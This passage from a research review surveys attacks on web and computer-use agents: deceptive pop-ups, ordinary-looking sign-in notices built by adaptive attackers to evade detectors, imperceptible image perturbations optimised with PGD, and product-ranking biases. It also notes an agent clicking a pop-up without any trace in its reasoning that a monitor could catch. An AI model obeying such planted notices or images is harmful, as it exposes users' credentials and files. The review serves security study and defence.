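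They also conclude that knowing the pop-up's position is relatively unimportant to an attacker. This is true for Set-of-Mark agents, which can read the number on the box. But with plain screenshots, the attack's success rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3% when the instruction gave no position, because the model was bad at working out coordinates. An advertiser often can't know where on the screen an ad will appear, so this weakness probably protected some users in 2024.

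Neither honest labels nor warnings in the system prompt helped much. When the researchers replaced "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT", agents still clicked the pop-ups on more than 55% of steps in all three settings. Telling agents to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect, perhaps because they couldn't tell pop-ups from the rest of the screen. Adding a rule to ignore instructions to click helped most with plain screenshots, but even there the agent clicked on 52% of steps. That rule might also make an agent ignore harmless instructions that it needs.

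The researchers read the reasoning that agents wrote before 100 successful clicks on OSWorld, 50 with plain screenshots and 50 with Set-of-Mark. In about nine in ten cases, the agents mentioned the coordinates or box number from the pop-up. With plain screenshots, they mentioned the "OK" button in 52% of cases and the hook in only 2%. With Set-of-Mark, they mentioned the hook in 62% and the button in 6%, probably because the hook also appeared in the alternative text.

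In some cases, agents clicked the pop-up without mentioning it in their reasoning. One agent, looking up flights on an airline's site, wrote that it would click the "From" field, which was the correct step, but then gave the pop-up's coordinates. Software that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of an attack would have found none.

Agents were most likely to resist the pop-ups when they had something more obvious to do. If the user wanted a fact that was already on the page, the agent usually gave the answer. If the user named a familiar tool, such as the terminal, the agent tended to type commands straight into it.

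### Counting steps and counting tasks

The 86% figure counts steps, but one click can be enough to cause harm. Users therefore need to know how likely an agent is to click at least once during a task. If an agent sees a pop-up at each of $n$ steps and clicks with probability $p$ each time, independently of the other steps, then

$$P(\text{at least one click}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a per-step click rate of $p$ = 5% and $n$ = 15 steps, the chance of at least one click during a task is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. A defence that cut clicks to one step in 20 would have a low per-step rate, but the agent would still click during more than half of its tasks.

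Steps in a real task aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Zhang, Yu and Yang tested GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and measured both the share of steps on which the agent clicked a pop-up and the share of tasks in which it clicked at least once. Repeating the warning about pop-ups at every step worked better than putting it in the system prompt, but the agent still clicked in 32% of tasks. When they changed the pop-up's wording slightly, as an attacker might, the agent clicked on 10.4% of steps and in 44% of tasks.

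If the steps had been independent, a per-step click rate of 10.4% would have led to a click in 81% of 15-step tasks. The observed per-task rate was lower, but still more than four times the per-step rate. Assuming independence overstates the risk when clicks are concentrated in a few tasks or when tasks end early. The difference between per-step and per-task rates matters most for good defences, since an agent that clicks on 90% of steps will also click in nearly every task.

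### Pop-ups that look like ordinary notices

The 2024 study did not examine what happened after an agent clicked, but *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attacks lead to harm. Its 306 test cases use mock versions of five services. The Amazon, Booking and BBC pages carry pop-ups, while the messenger and email inbox contain planted messages. The attacker is assumed to know nothing about the user or how the agent works. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, reports that the benchmark's published attack success rates for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet range from 51% to 100%, depending on the service. These rates count only attacks in which the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal.

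VPI-Bench's pop-ups openly state the harmful task, such as uploading one of the user's files, so a detector that reads the screen could catch it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark whose pop-ups leave the harmful task out. It uses six notices that would look normal on most sites: two human-verification checks, two sign-in prompts, and two requests for permission to send notifications or add a browser extension.

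Each notice has a title, a short text and one button, whose destination appears only in the page's code. The button downloads a file, opens a sign-in form or opens a page that asks the visitor to grant a permission. Combining six notices, three destinations and ten websites gives 180 pages. The researchers built one set for agents that receive only a screenshot and another for agents that also receive a numbered list of the page's clickable elements, making 360 pages in total.

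The benchmark has three measures of how far an attack gets:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- **Compromise:** it requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

If a detector raises an alarm, the run ends, and actions that the alarm blocked don't count. Downloads don't require visiting another page, so they count only towards compromise, which can therefore be higher than engagement.

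The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from 2025, which attempted each page three times. Without a defence, the agent with the element list was compromised in 89.3% of runs and the screenshot-only agent in 92.0%. The agent with the list was compromised in all 180 download runs and in 302 of the 360 runs that involved a sign-in or permission page. The screenshot-only agent found and clicked the buttons although none of the notices gave coordinates, so the weakness that limited the 2024 attack had disappeared, even in a small model.

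These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary browsing. The notices offer no way to decline and the website behind them is just a picture, so an agent that ignored the notice would still have been unable to search for the cheapest television or book a room. The rates also count an agent as compromised if it types anything into the sign-in form, even if it isn't a real password.

### Defences against ordinary-looking notices

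Zhang, Zhong and colleagues first tested their default pages on agents with defences, then let an attacker adapt the pages to each defence. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its internal parameters. A language model rewrote the notice's title, text and button label and could change the background. It had up to ten tries per page, with feedback from the defence or the agent after each one. The researchers then ran its best version three more times.

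The table gives compromise rates in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, with and without the element list.

| Defence | With list, default page | With list, adapted page | Screenshot only, default page | Screenshot only, adapted page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| The 2024 study's warning about pop-ups | 91.9 | 94.8 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Examples of safe reasoning in the prompt | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
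| WARD-2B, a page detector | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |

Adapted attacks compromised the agents in about 92% of runs across all the defences tested. That average includes several defences that had barely worked against the default pages, so the results for those that had worked are more informative. SnapGuard looked strongest at first, but nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity. Plain borders triggered that measure, though they have little to do with whether a notice is deceptive, and the adapted pages mostly got past SnapGuard.

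DeAction compares each proposed action with the user's task. It often blocked clicks on the notification and browser-extension notices because those clicks were unrelated to the task. But it also raised false alarms on harmless pages, in 43 of 60 runs when the agent used the element list and in 5 of 60 when the agent used only screenshots.

The same defences did much better when the attack's purpose was visible. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction reduced compromise to zero against pop-ups from VPI-Bench for the agent with the element list. Without a defence, that agent tried to follow the pop-up in 98.8% of runs but completed the harmful task in 35.1%. It succeeded in 59 of 63 runs that only required uploading a file, but in one of 108 that also required deleting or editing one. Ordinary-looking notices are therefore harder to detect and require less skill from the agent, because a single click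 or a few typed words can complete the attack.

The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The retrained version stopped every default attack, but it had seen those pages in training, and the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt to it. It also flagged many harmless pop-ups, which the researchers made by replacing the deceptive text with legitimate notices and removing the harmful destinations. Its false positive rate was 38.9% with screenshots alone and 76.7% with the element list, compared with 1.1% for the original detector. On harmless versions of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, the rates were 45.6% and 42.1%.

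A detector with false positive rates this high would interrupt users constantly, because cookie banners and sign-in prompts are so common. A genuine sign-in notice and a fake one can look identical and differ only in where the button leads. Limiting what a click can do avoids this problem because it doesn't require telling the two apart.

### Whether the attacker needs to know the task

In the 2024 study, attackers did much worse when they had to guess the user's request, which suggested that strangers on the web would struggle to use pop-ups well. Those pop-ups were presented as the user's task itself, so they had to match it. Later attacks need less information because they claim that the session has expired, which could interrupt almost any task.

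AdaptiveVPI assumes the attacker knows the user's task, but its default notices don't use that knowledge. The same six texts appear on all ten websites, whether the user wants a babysitter or a news summary, and they still compromised about nine in ten runs.

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which the attacker knows neither the user's task nor the model or software behind the agent. The attacker copies a real web page and adds a pop-up with a reason to log in, a login button and a close button. The login button opens a form that the attacker controls.

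To write the reason for logging in, a language model summarises the page and invents a harmless task that someone might do there. It then drafts a statement that makes logging in seem necessary to continue. Two other models, one with a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions, predict what an agent would do on seeing the statement. If both predict a click on the login button, the attacker uses the statement. Otherwise, the system rewrites it and tests it again.

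The researchers tested this on four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2), using copies of 80 web pages and 1,175 ordinary tasks. On average, agents clicked the login button in 93% of tasks and entered private information in 86%. On every page, the attack succeeded against each model at least once within nine attempts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped after opening the form, whereas Claude and Gemini usually completed it, so the persistence that normally makes an agent more useful helped the attacker.

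The close button makes this stronger evidence than AdaptiveVPI, because these agents had a way to refuse. But the attacker controls the whole copied page and has to get the agent to visit it. The agents also received the private information with their task, so the 86% applies to users who give their agents such details. An agent without a password can't enter it in a form, though it might still reveal a name or address.

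A pop-up can also draw on what the agent has been doing. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) generated pop-ups during 50 desktop tasks without using the user's request. One model described the last three screenshots, and GPT-4o turned the description into a notice that something was blocking the agent's work, such as a locked file or a missing component. Each pop-up had a button to accept the claim and one to reject it. Both closed the pop-up, so the agent could reject the claim and return to its task.

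Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the false claim at least once in three runs on 94% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 44%. Both are 2025 models. Because Opus had three chances to fail each task, its average rate for a single run could be from about 15% to 44%. Sonnet failed more consistently, accepting the claim in all three runs on at least 60% of tasks. The researchers found that Opus sometimes questioned where a pop-up had come from and concluded that it wasn't a real Chrome message, while Sonnet accepted it as genuine.

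An attacker who can read the agent's last three screenshots has more access than a stranger on the web would usually have. A site owner could get similar information by recording what visitors do on the site, but an advertiser usually couldn't. The harm was also hypothetical, since the test counted clicks on the accept button and nothing happened after a click.

Attacks without text require the attacker to have more information. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added harmless icons, with no instructions, to screenshots to draw clicks away from the correct button. After a first success, agents clicked a planted icon in more than 15% of further trials, compared with under 1% when the icons were random. To choose and place the icons, the attacker had to know the agent's current step and the location of the correct button, neither of which is needed to write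 a plausible sign-in notice.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these high rates come from small models or from commercial models that are at least a year old. Saban reran part of VPI-Bench on two stronger models from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents took a step towards the attacker's goal in only one of 30 trials with pop-ups. They did so in five of 20 trials with planted emails and chat messages.

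Older models had done far worse on the same benchmark. When Ding and colleagues ran 216 of its cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded on 65.3%, again counting a case if any of three runs succeeded. In Anthropic's own tests, which Saban cites, the success rate of prompt injection in the browser also fell, from 49.4% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

Saban's evidence is too thin to support the conclusion that current models have effectively shut out the kind of pop-up that Zhang, Yu and Yang studied. With one attempt in 30 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The comparison with the older 86% is also rough, because that figure is a percentage of steps and Saban counted whole trials. Saban also used VPI-Bench's fixed pop-ups, which are openly harmful. Even small detectors can stop those, so a low rate doesn't show that the models would also resist an ordinary-looking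 sign-in notice.

An agent that resists fixed attacks may still fail against an attacker who revises them. *SIR* (2026) tested prompt injection on computer-operating agents, though it did not focus on pop-ups. An attacker that learned from its failures succeeded 54% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 24% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best of three other methods, including MUZZLE, succeeded 16%, 12% and 14% of the time, respectively.

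AdaptiveVPI combines ordinary-looking notices with an attacker who adapts. It also tested pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average compromise rates ranged from 84% to 95%, so an attacker can develop pop-ups on one small model and use them on another. The paper didn't test any of the strongest commercial models, and whether these pop-ups would work on models like Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is still unknown.

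## Images altered below the threshold of human notice

Users can usually see any pop-up that an agent sees, but they may not notice an altered photo. A seller can change the pixels of a product picture so slightly that shoppers still see the same Bluetooth speaker, while the agent's model misidentifies it or becomes much more likely to choose it. Researchers have used this technique to take over agents and to bias their choices between products.

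### How a small change alters what the model sees

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The attacker moves each number slightly up or down, and the full set of changes, $\delta$, is the perturbation. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, limits how far any single number may move:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The expression on the left is the largest change in the set. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, judge that people either won't notice a change this small or will take it for poor image quality. Many attacks use twice that budget, 16/255.

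A vision-language model processes a picture through an image encoder, a neural network that divides the picture into small squares and converts each square into a vector (a list of numbers). The language model takes in these vectors along with the words of the request. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from 2025, each square covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect when they are coordinated. Suppose that one number in the vector is the sum of the 3,072 colour values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. An attacker who knows these weights can move every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, for a total change of 3,072$\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes the sum by only $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon$, or about 55$\epsilon$.

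Real encoders aren't simple sums, so the attacker has to find the right directions step by step. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update hundreds or thousands of times:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

The loss $L$ falls as the attacker's desired output becomes more likely, and is usually the negative logarithm of that output's probability. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value, and $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only the direction, up or down. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves, and the minus sign moves it in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then reduces any change over the budget to the limit. An attacker who controls only one photo also resets all changes outside it to zero.

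Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, so PGD is a white-box method. It also has to work backwards through every change made to the photo before it reaches the model. Ordinary resizing software doesn't allow this, so attackers replace it with a close approximation while they optimise.

### False captions and borrowed encoders

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that ran on closed models such as GPT-4o but got image captions from an open captioning model. Their benchmark, VWA-Adv, has 200 tasks on the shopping, classified-ads and forum sites of VisualWebArena. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who may alter one photo, within a perturbation budget of 16/256. The photo takes up less than 5% of the page.

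The researchers ran PGD on the captioning model until it output text of their choice instead of a description of the photo. That text might be a description of the item in a different colour, a claim that it was the cheapest on the page, or an instruction to the agent to put it in the cart. A photo can therefore carry a prompt injection that people looking at the page cannot read.

The attacker achieved their goal in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V (2023) and 31% with GPT-4o (2024). Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did better because OpenAI had trained it to give outside text less authority. The captioning model included the attacker's text in 92% of its captions. These rates apply to agents that started on the page with the altered photo and to tasks that an agent could complete without an attack.

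A second model that checked the agent's work helped only if the attacker hadn't fooled it too. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 31% to 25% when the checker received an accurate caption of the image, but rose to 36% when it received a false one. The misled checker approved more of the harmful actions and sometimes rejected correct ones.

If the agent has no open captioning model, the attacker can optimise the photo on other encoders and hope that the effect carries over. The usual choice is CLIP, a family of public models trained to match pictures with captions. Each has an image encoder $E_x$ and a text encoder $E_y$, which produce similar vectors for a picture and a caption that fit together. Wu and colleagues chose a target text $z$, such as a white phone, and a text to avoid, $z^-$, such as the black phone actually in the photo $x$. They then looked for the perturbation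 that maximised

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \Big[\cos\big(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta), E_y^{(i)}(z)\big) - \cos\big(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta), E_y^{(i)}(z^-)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum runs over four CLIP models. Increasing the sum makes the photo's vector more like that of a white phone and less like that of a black one.

This can work on a closed model because encoders that learn from similar pictures tend to pick up similar features. A change that fools four encoders at once is more likely to exploit a feature that a fifth one shares. When the researchers showed GPT-4V the altered photos on their own, it gave the target description for 71% of them. The rate was only 9% to 31% for photos optimised on a single CLIP model. Optimising at a low resolution of 180 pixels also helped, probably because a larger image gives PGD more room to exploit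 quirks of the particular encoders.

The method worked much less well on whole agents. It succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own caption for each photo, and in 10% when it saw only the screenshot. A simplified test pointed to two reasons, the photo's small size within the screenshot and the accurate text beside it. A photo 256 pixels wide in a 512-pixel screenshot fooled the model 55% of the time, compared with 29% for a 128-pixel photo in a 2,048-pixel screenshot. Adding text that described the real item lowered these rates to 38% and 13%. The attack is therefore harder on shop listings, which usually have a small photo next to an accurate title.

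### Tuning pixels on the agent's own model

An attacker who knows which open model an agent runs on can optimise the image directly on that model. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to whole web pages, in an attack now called WebInject. The attacker needs the model's parameters and a site owner's control over the page's code, which redraws the page with slightly different pixels.

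The main difficulty is that the pixels in the screenshot differ slightly from those the browser draws, because each type of monitor has a colour profile that adjusts them. When the researchers ignored this adjustment, the attack never worked. They then trained a small neural network to imitate a monitor's adjustment and ran PGD through it for 2,500 steps, with a budget of 16/255. With this change, agents built on five open models from 2024 and 2025 produced exactly the attacker's action, usually a click at a random point on the screen, in 96% to 98% of trials.

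Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, needed to control only about a seventh of the screen. Their malicious image patches sit in a desktop wallpaper or the picture in a social media post, so an attacker could spread them by posting the image. The researchers attacked agents that use Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from 2024, to operate a Windows computer. The patches made the model write one of two complete short programs, which the agent's software then ran. One program opened a website of the attacker's choice and the other filled the computer's memory.

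A patch optimised for one request and one screen always worked on that pair but never on a different screen. The researchers then optimised patches on 12 requests and 12 screens together, which took at least 20,000 steps, compared with at most 3,000 for a single pair. On new requests and new screens, these patches succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose with some randomness. When the agent had first opened a browser and navigated to the social media site on its own, the patches succeeded on new screens in 42% to 67% of trials without randomness.

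Advertisers usually control a smaller area. In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has the model's parameters and controls a square of about 300 × 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot. An image generator first redraws the advert so that it looks natural but steers the model towards the attacker's action. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then adjusts the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are least likely to notice changes, within a budget of 16/255.

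The researchers tested this on screenshots from 163 real web tasks. SeeAct, the two-stage agent from the hidden-field attacks, chose the attacker's action and the matching page element in 70% to 97% of tasks, depending on which of four open models it used. A simpler agent running on Qwen2.5-VL did so in 98.5% of tasks.

It is less certain whether people would notice these adverts. Thirty participants saw pairs of screenshots, one with MIRAGE's advert and one with another attack, and said which looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in only 22 of 300 comparisons. But most of the other attacks put visible instructions on the page, so the study shows that MIRAGE is less obvious than these, not that a person would miss it. The budget also limits the final adjustment but not the redrawing, and the result can look odd on a plain, light background.

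### Drawing the agent to one product

A seller may benefit most if the agent picks the seller's product. This is hard to achieve with a fixed target output because the right output depends on the page. Many agents choose an item by its label, and a speaker labelled 3 today may be labelled 5 after the shop reorders its results.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) solve this with an attack called WebMirage, described in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. While optimising the photo, they repeatedly rebuild the page with the photo in a different slot among different products, updating the target label each time. They also trace the agent's code to find which words of the model's output the software uses, such as the label and "click", and ignore the rest. This cut the average target output from 88 tokens to about 10 and raised the success rate from 70%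 to 92%.

The attacker needs the model's parameters and the agent's code, but can change only one image on the site, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The 92% success rate is an average over four agent set-ups, six open models (mostly from 2023 and 2024) and 2,250 tasks. It covers only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item before the attack, so the starting rate was zero. When the researchers let SeeAct continue, it bought the attacker's product, booked the attacker's room or selected the attacker's service provider in 87% of its tasks.

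This attack is close to preference manipulation, although the paper's title uses the word "hijack". The altered item competes with others that would also satisfy the user, and agents chose it in at most 3% of cases when it was unrelated to the request.

Seip and Hein set out to bias choices from the start. Their attack, PRAC, works on the model's attention. As a model writes each word, it gives a weight to every earlier part of its input, including each square of the screenshot, and parts with more weight have more influence. PRAC changes the photo to raise the average of

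$$\log \frac{\Psi(t, P)}{\Psi(t, V)}$$

where $\Psi(t, P)$ is the attention that output word $t$ gives to the squares of the product photo and $\Psi(t, V)$ is the attention it gives to the whole screenshot. The ratio would be 1 if the model attended only to that photo. The formula contains no label or coordinates, so the same goal applies wherever the photo appears. The attacker still needs the model's parameters to calculate it.

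The experiments used a mock fashion shop that showed five products of the requested type. The researchers altered 40 product photos with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested each in all five positions against competing products not used in the optimisation. With five different sets of standing instructions for the agent, this came to about 5,000 trials per model. All the models were open models from 2025 and early 2026. The table gives selection rates in percent, averaged over the five sets of instructions. Chance is 20%.

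| Model | Unaltered photo | Visible request written on the photo | Pixels tuned on the output text | PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 40 | 51 | 89 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 23 | 41 | 58 | 79 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19 | 23 | 81 | 98 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 21 | 38 | 55 | 69 |
| Average | 20.7 | 35.5 | 61.1 | 83.7 |

The invisible change was more than twice as effective as openly asking the agent to choose the product. Kimi-VL strongly favoured whichever product came first, which made the written request almost useless, but PRAC overcame this bias. Photos optimised on CLIP, following Wu and colleagues' method, had no effect, with an average selection rate of 19.7%. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the target texts here were general praise such as "good quality", and a model may be easier to mislead about what an item is than about how good it is.

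The shop left out prices, so the agents had little besides pictures and names to choose by. On a mock booking site with eight listings, which also showed prices and ratings, PRAC's average selection rate was 50.5%, compared with 11.2% for unaltered photos. The photos were also smaller there, so the extra information can't account for the whole drop. The rate ranged from 26% for GLM-4.6V to 89% for Qwen3-VL. A real seller could also rewrite the listing's text, as Jiang and colleagues did.

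### What weakens these attacks

Resizing images helps mainly against attackers who haven't planned for it. MIRAGE's success rate fell when the agent's screen resolution differed from the one used to optimise the attack, but Dai and colleagues expect that varying the size during optimisation would prevent the drop. Changing the size at which GPT-4V saw Wu and colleagues' CLIP-optimised photos made almost no difference to the attack's success.

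Compression, blur and noise disturb the pattern more directly. Han and colleagues applied each to every product photo on the page. WebMirage's success rate fell from 92% to 75% with ordinary JPEG compression, to 83% with a slight blur and to 81% with random noise of up to 8/255. As the earlier arithmetic suggests, random noise has to be strong to drown out a coordinated change. Noise of up to 16/255 cut the success rate to 46%, but it also damaged what the agents needed to see, and their accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to 59%. JPEG compression and blur also weakened PRAC substantially, but Seip and Hein recovered much of the loss by including compression in the optimisation.

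A smaller perturbation budget also weakens the attack. On shopping tasks, WebMirage succeeded 94% of the time at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255. Tools that scan for planted text or risky actions offer little protection against such subtle changes. None of the three existing defences Han and colleagues tried lowered the success rate by more than about five percentage points.

Changes to the page's layout were a serious obstacle for the first malicious image patches, but optimising over many layouts largely removes it. In a test with four suitable products, WebMirage still succeeded 80% of the time after the photo was moved to new positions among unfamiliar products. Han and colleagues had more success in blocking attacks by replacing the agent's short labels with random six-character codes, which cut the attack success rate on shopping tasks from 94% to 12%. However, the agents could hardly use these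 codes and completed only 16% of ordinary tasks.

An attacker's biggest obstacle is not knowing which model the agent uses. The table compares results from Aichberger et al., Dai et al., Han et al., and Seip and Hein.

| Attack | Models used in the optimisation | Close relatives of those models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image patches | 100% | Failed on the one tested | – |
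| MIRAGE | 70–99% | – | 8–15% |
| WebMirage | 92% | 81–94% | 5–24% |
| PRAC (chance is 20%) | 84% | 35–94% | Close to the rate for unaltered photos |

Companies often build agents by training an open model further, but this doesn't reliably protect the agents from manipulation. Three of the four retrained models in Seip and Hein's test were about as easy to manipulate as the originals. An attacker can also optimise one photo on several open models at once. Using three models lowered PRAC's success rate on each by 5 to 24 percentage points, and the attack still had little effect on two small closed models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

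MIRAGE succeeded in 8% of tasks on GPT-5.4 and 13% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The better of two plain written instructions in the same part of the page succeeded in 14% and 12%, so the invisible attack had no clear advantage against closed models except being harder to see.

That protection may not last. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) introduces VISTA, a method that questions an open model about a picture to find the regions where changes are most likely to mislead other models. It reached success rates of up to 93% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any trial queries to these closed models, typically changing each colour value by no more than about 8 steps out of 255. Those are best-case figures from tests of how models interpret pictures. On a shop page, an attacker would still have to overcome the small photos and accurate titles that weakened the CLIP attack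 in 2024.

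## Biases in how agents choose among products

Most shopping agents have preferences their users didn't ask for. Kimi-VL, for example, favors the first product on the page. A seller or platform can exploit these preferences without injecting instructions or altering images.

### Changing one thing at a time

If an agent often buys the speaker at the top left of the page, it may favour that spot, or the shop may put its best speaker there. Random assignment separates the two explanations. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that shows eight listings in two rows of four. For each of eight product types, such as staplers and washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the listings, assigning badges at random and varying the prices, ratings and review counts. They told the agent only to choose a good product for a typical person. Because spots and badges were assigned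 at random, differences in product quality can't explain why an agent favours a particular spot or badge across thousands of pages.

The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. Each listing $j$ gets a score $U_j$, which adds up the contributions of its position, badges, price, rating, number of reviews and general appeal. The probability that the agent picks it is

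$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

A feature that adds $\beta$ to the score multiplies the odds of selection by $e^{\beta}$. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The badge would raise a listing's chance of selection from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

A simpler test uses listings that differ only in one feature, such as price, that should decide the choice, so differences in taste can't justify picking a worse is listing. When one item cost 1% less than the others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought a more expensive one in more than 63% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in 25%. Both are 2024 models, and newer ones did better. But when one item had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a different item in 28.7% of trials.

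### Position, badges and ratings

The fitted coefficients imply that if all eight listings were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one 37% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 the second in the top row 27% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third in the top row 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The best column differs between models, so a seller can't buy one spot that is best for every agent.

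The next table shows how a single change to a listing that the agent picks 10% of the time affects its selection rate. Each value is the new rate in percent. The rows for reviews and price are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
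| Twice as many reviews | 12.9 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Price, ratings and reviews shifted the agents' choices in the direction expected of a sensible shopper, and the agents' sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for people. A tag warning that few items remained had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1, but it made Gemini less likely to choose the product.

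The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list without images, so they don't come from the look of the page. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effects can change between versions of a model. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release favoured the top. Allouah and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025, and their poster for the later version covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that badges, price and ratings affected choices in the same directions as before, and that position effects still varied by model.

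Position seems to affect agents less when they reason more. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people and relied less on rank when deciding which listings to inspect. Position affected their final choices mainly at lower reasoning effort.

Agents can favor the first offer they receive even more strongly than the first one listed. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where businesses send proposals to customers' agents, the first business to respond had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, without waiting to compare it with another.

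### Ratings, prices and nudges

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents two product pages in separate tabs and asked them to put the better product in the cart. Their software, ABxLab, edits web pages before the agent receives them. In some trials, it added a nudge to one of the pages, a single sentence below the title stating, for example, that the product is a best seller or ships free.

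The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, most of them from 2025. They used pairs of products with similar ratings and prices, then pairs with equal ratings, and finally pairs with equal ratings and prices. Thirty people also chose a product from each pair in the first set. The table shows how much the probability of choosing a product changed, in percentage points, for six of the models.

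| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, with ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – |

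GPT-4.1 Nano barely responded to ratings, prices or nudges because it nearly always took the product it saw first. Most of the other models seem to choose by rating, then by price if the ratings are equal. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 to 93 points once the ratings matched. When the prices matched too, the nudge often determined the choice. Nudges therefore help sellers most when their products are much like their rivals'. The most effective nudge claimed that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the item its top pick.

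Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often three to ten times as susceptible as people, or more. But their human baseline comes from just 30 participants, and only the nudge had a statistically significant effect on them. The agents' response to ratings is also not clearly a fault. An agent that always buys the better-rated of two similar products may be serving its user well, although the researchers point out that ratings are often a poor guide to measured quality.

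Sensitivity to order is harder to defend because it doesn't help the user. With ratings and prices equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the product it viewed second by 47 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 24. GPT-5 had no significant preference for the first or second product.

The nudges worked partly because the request left so much open. Adding a line stating that the user distrusts expert recommendations almost eliminated their effect. When the line stated that the user values such recommendations highly, the agents followed the nudge nearly every time and largely stopped weighing price and rating.

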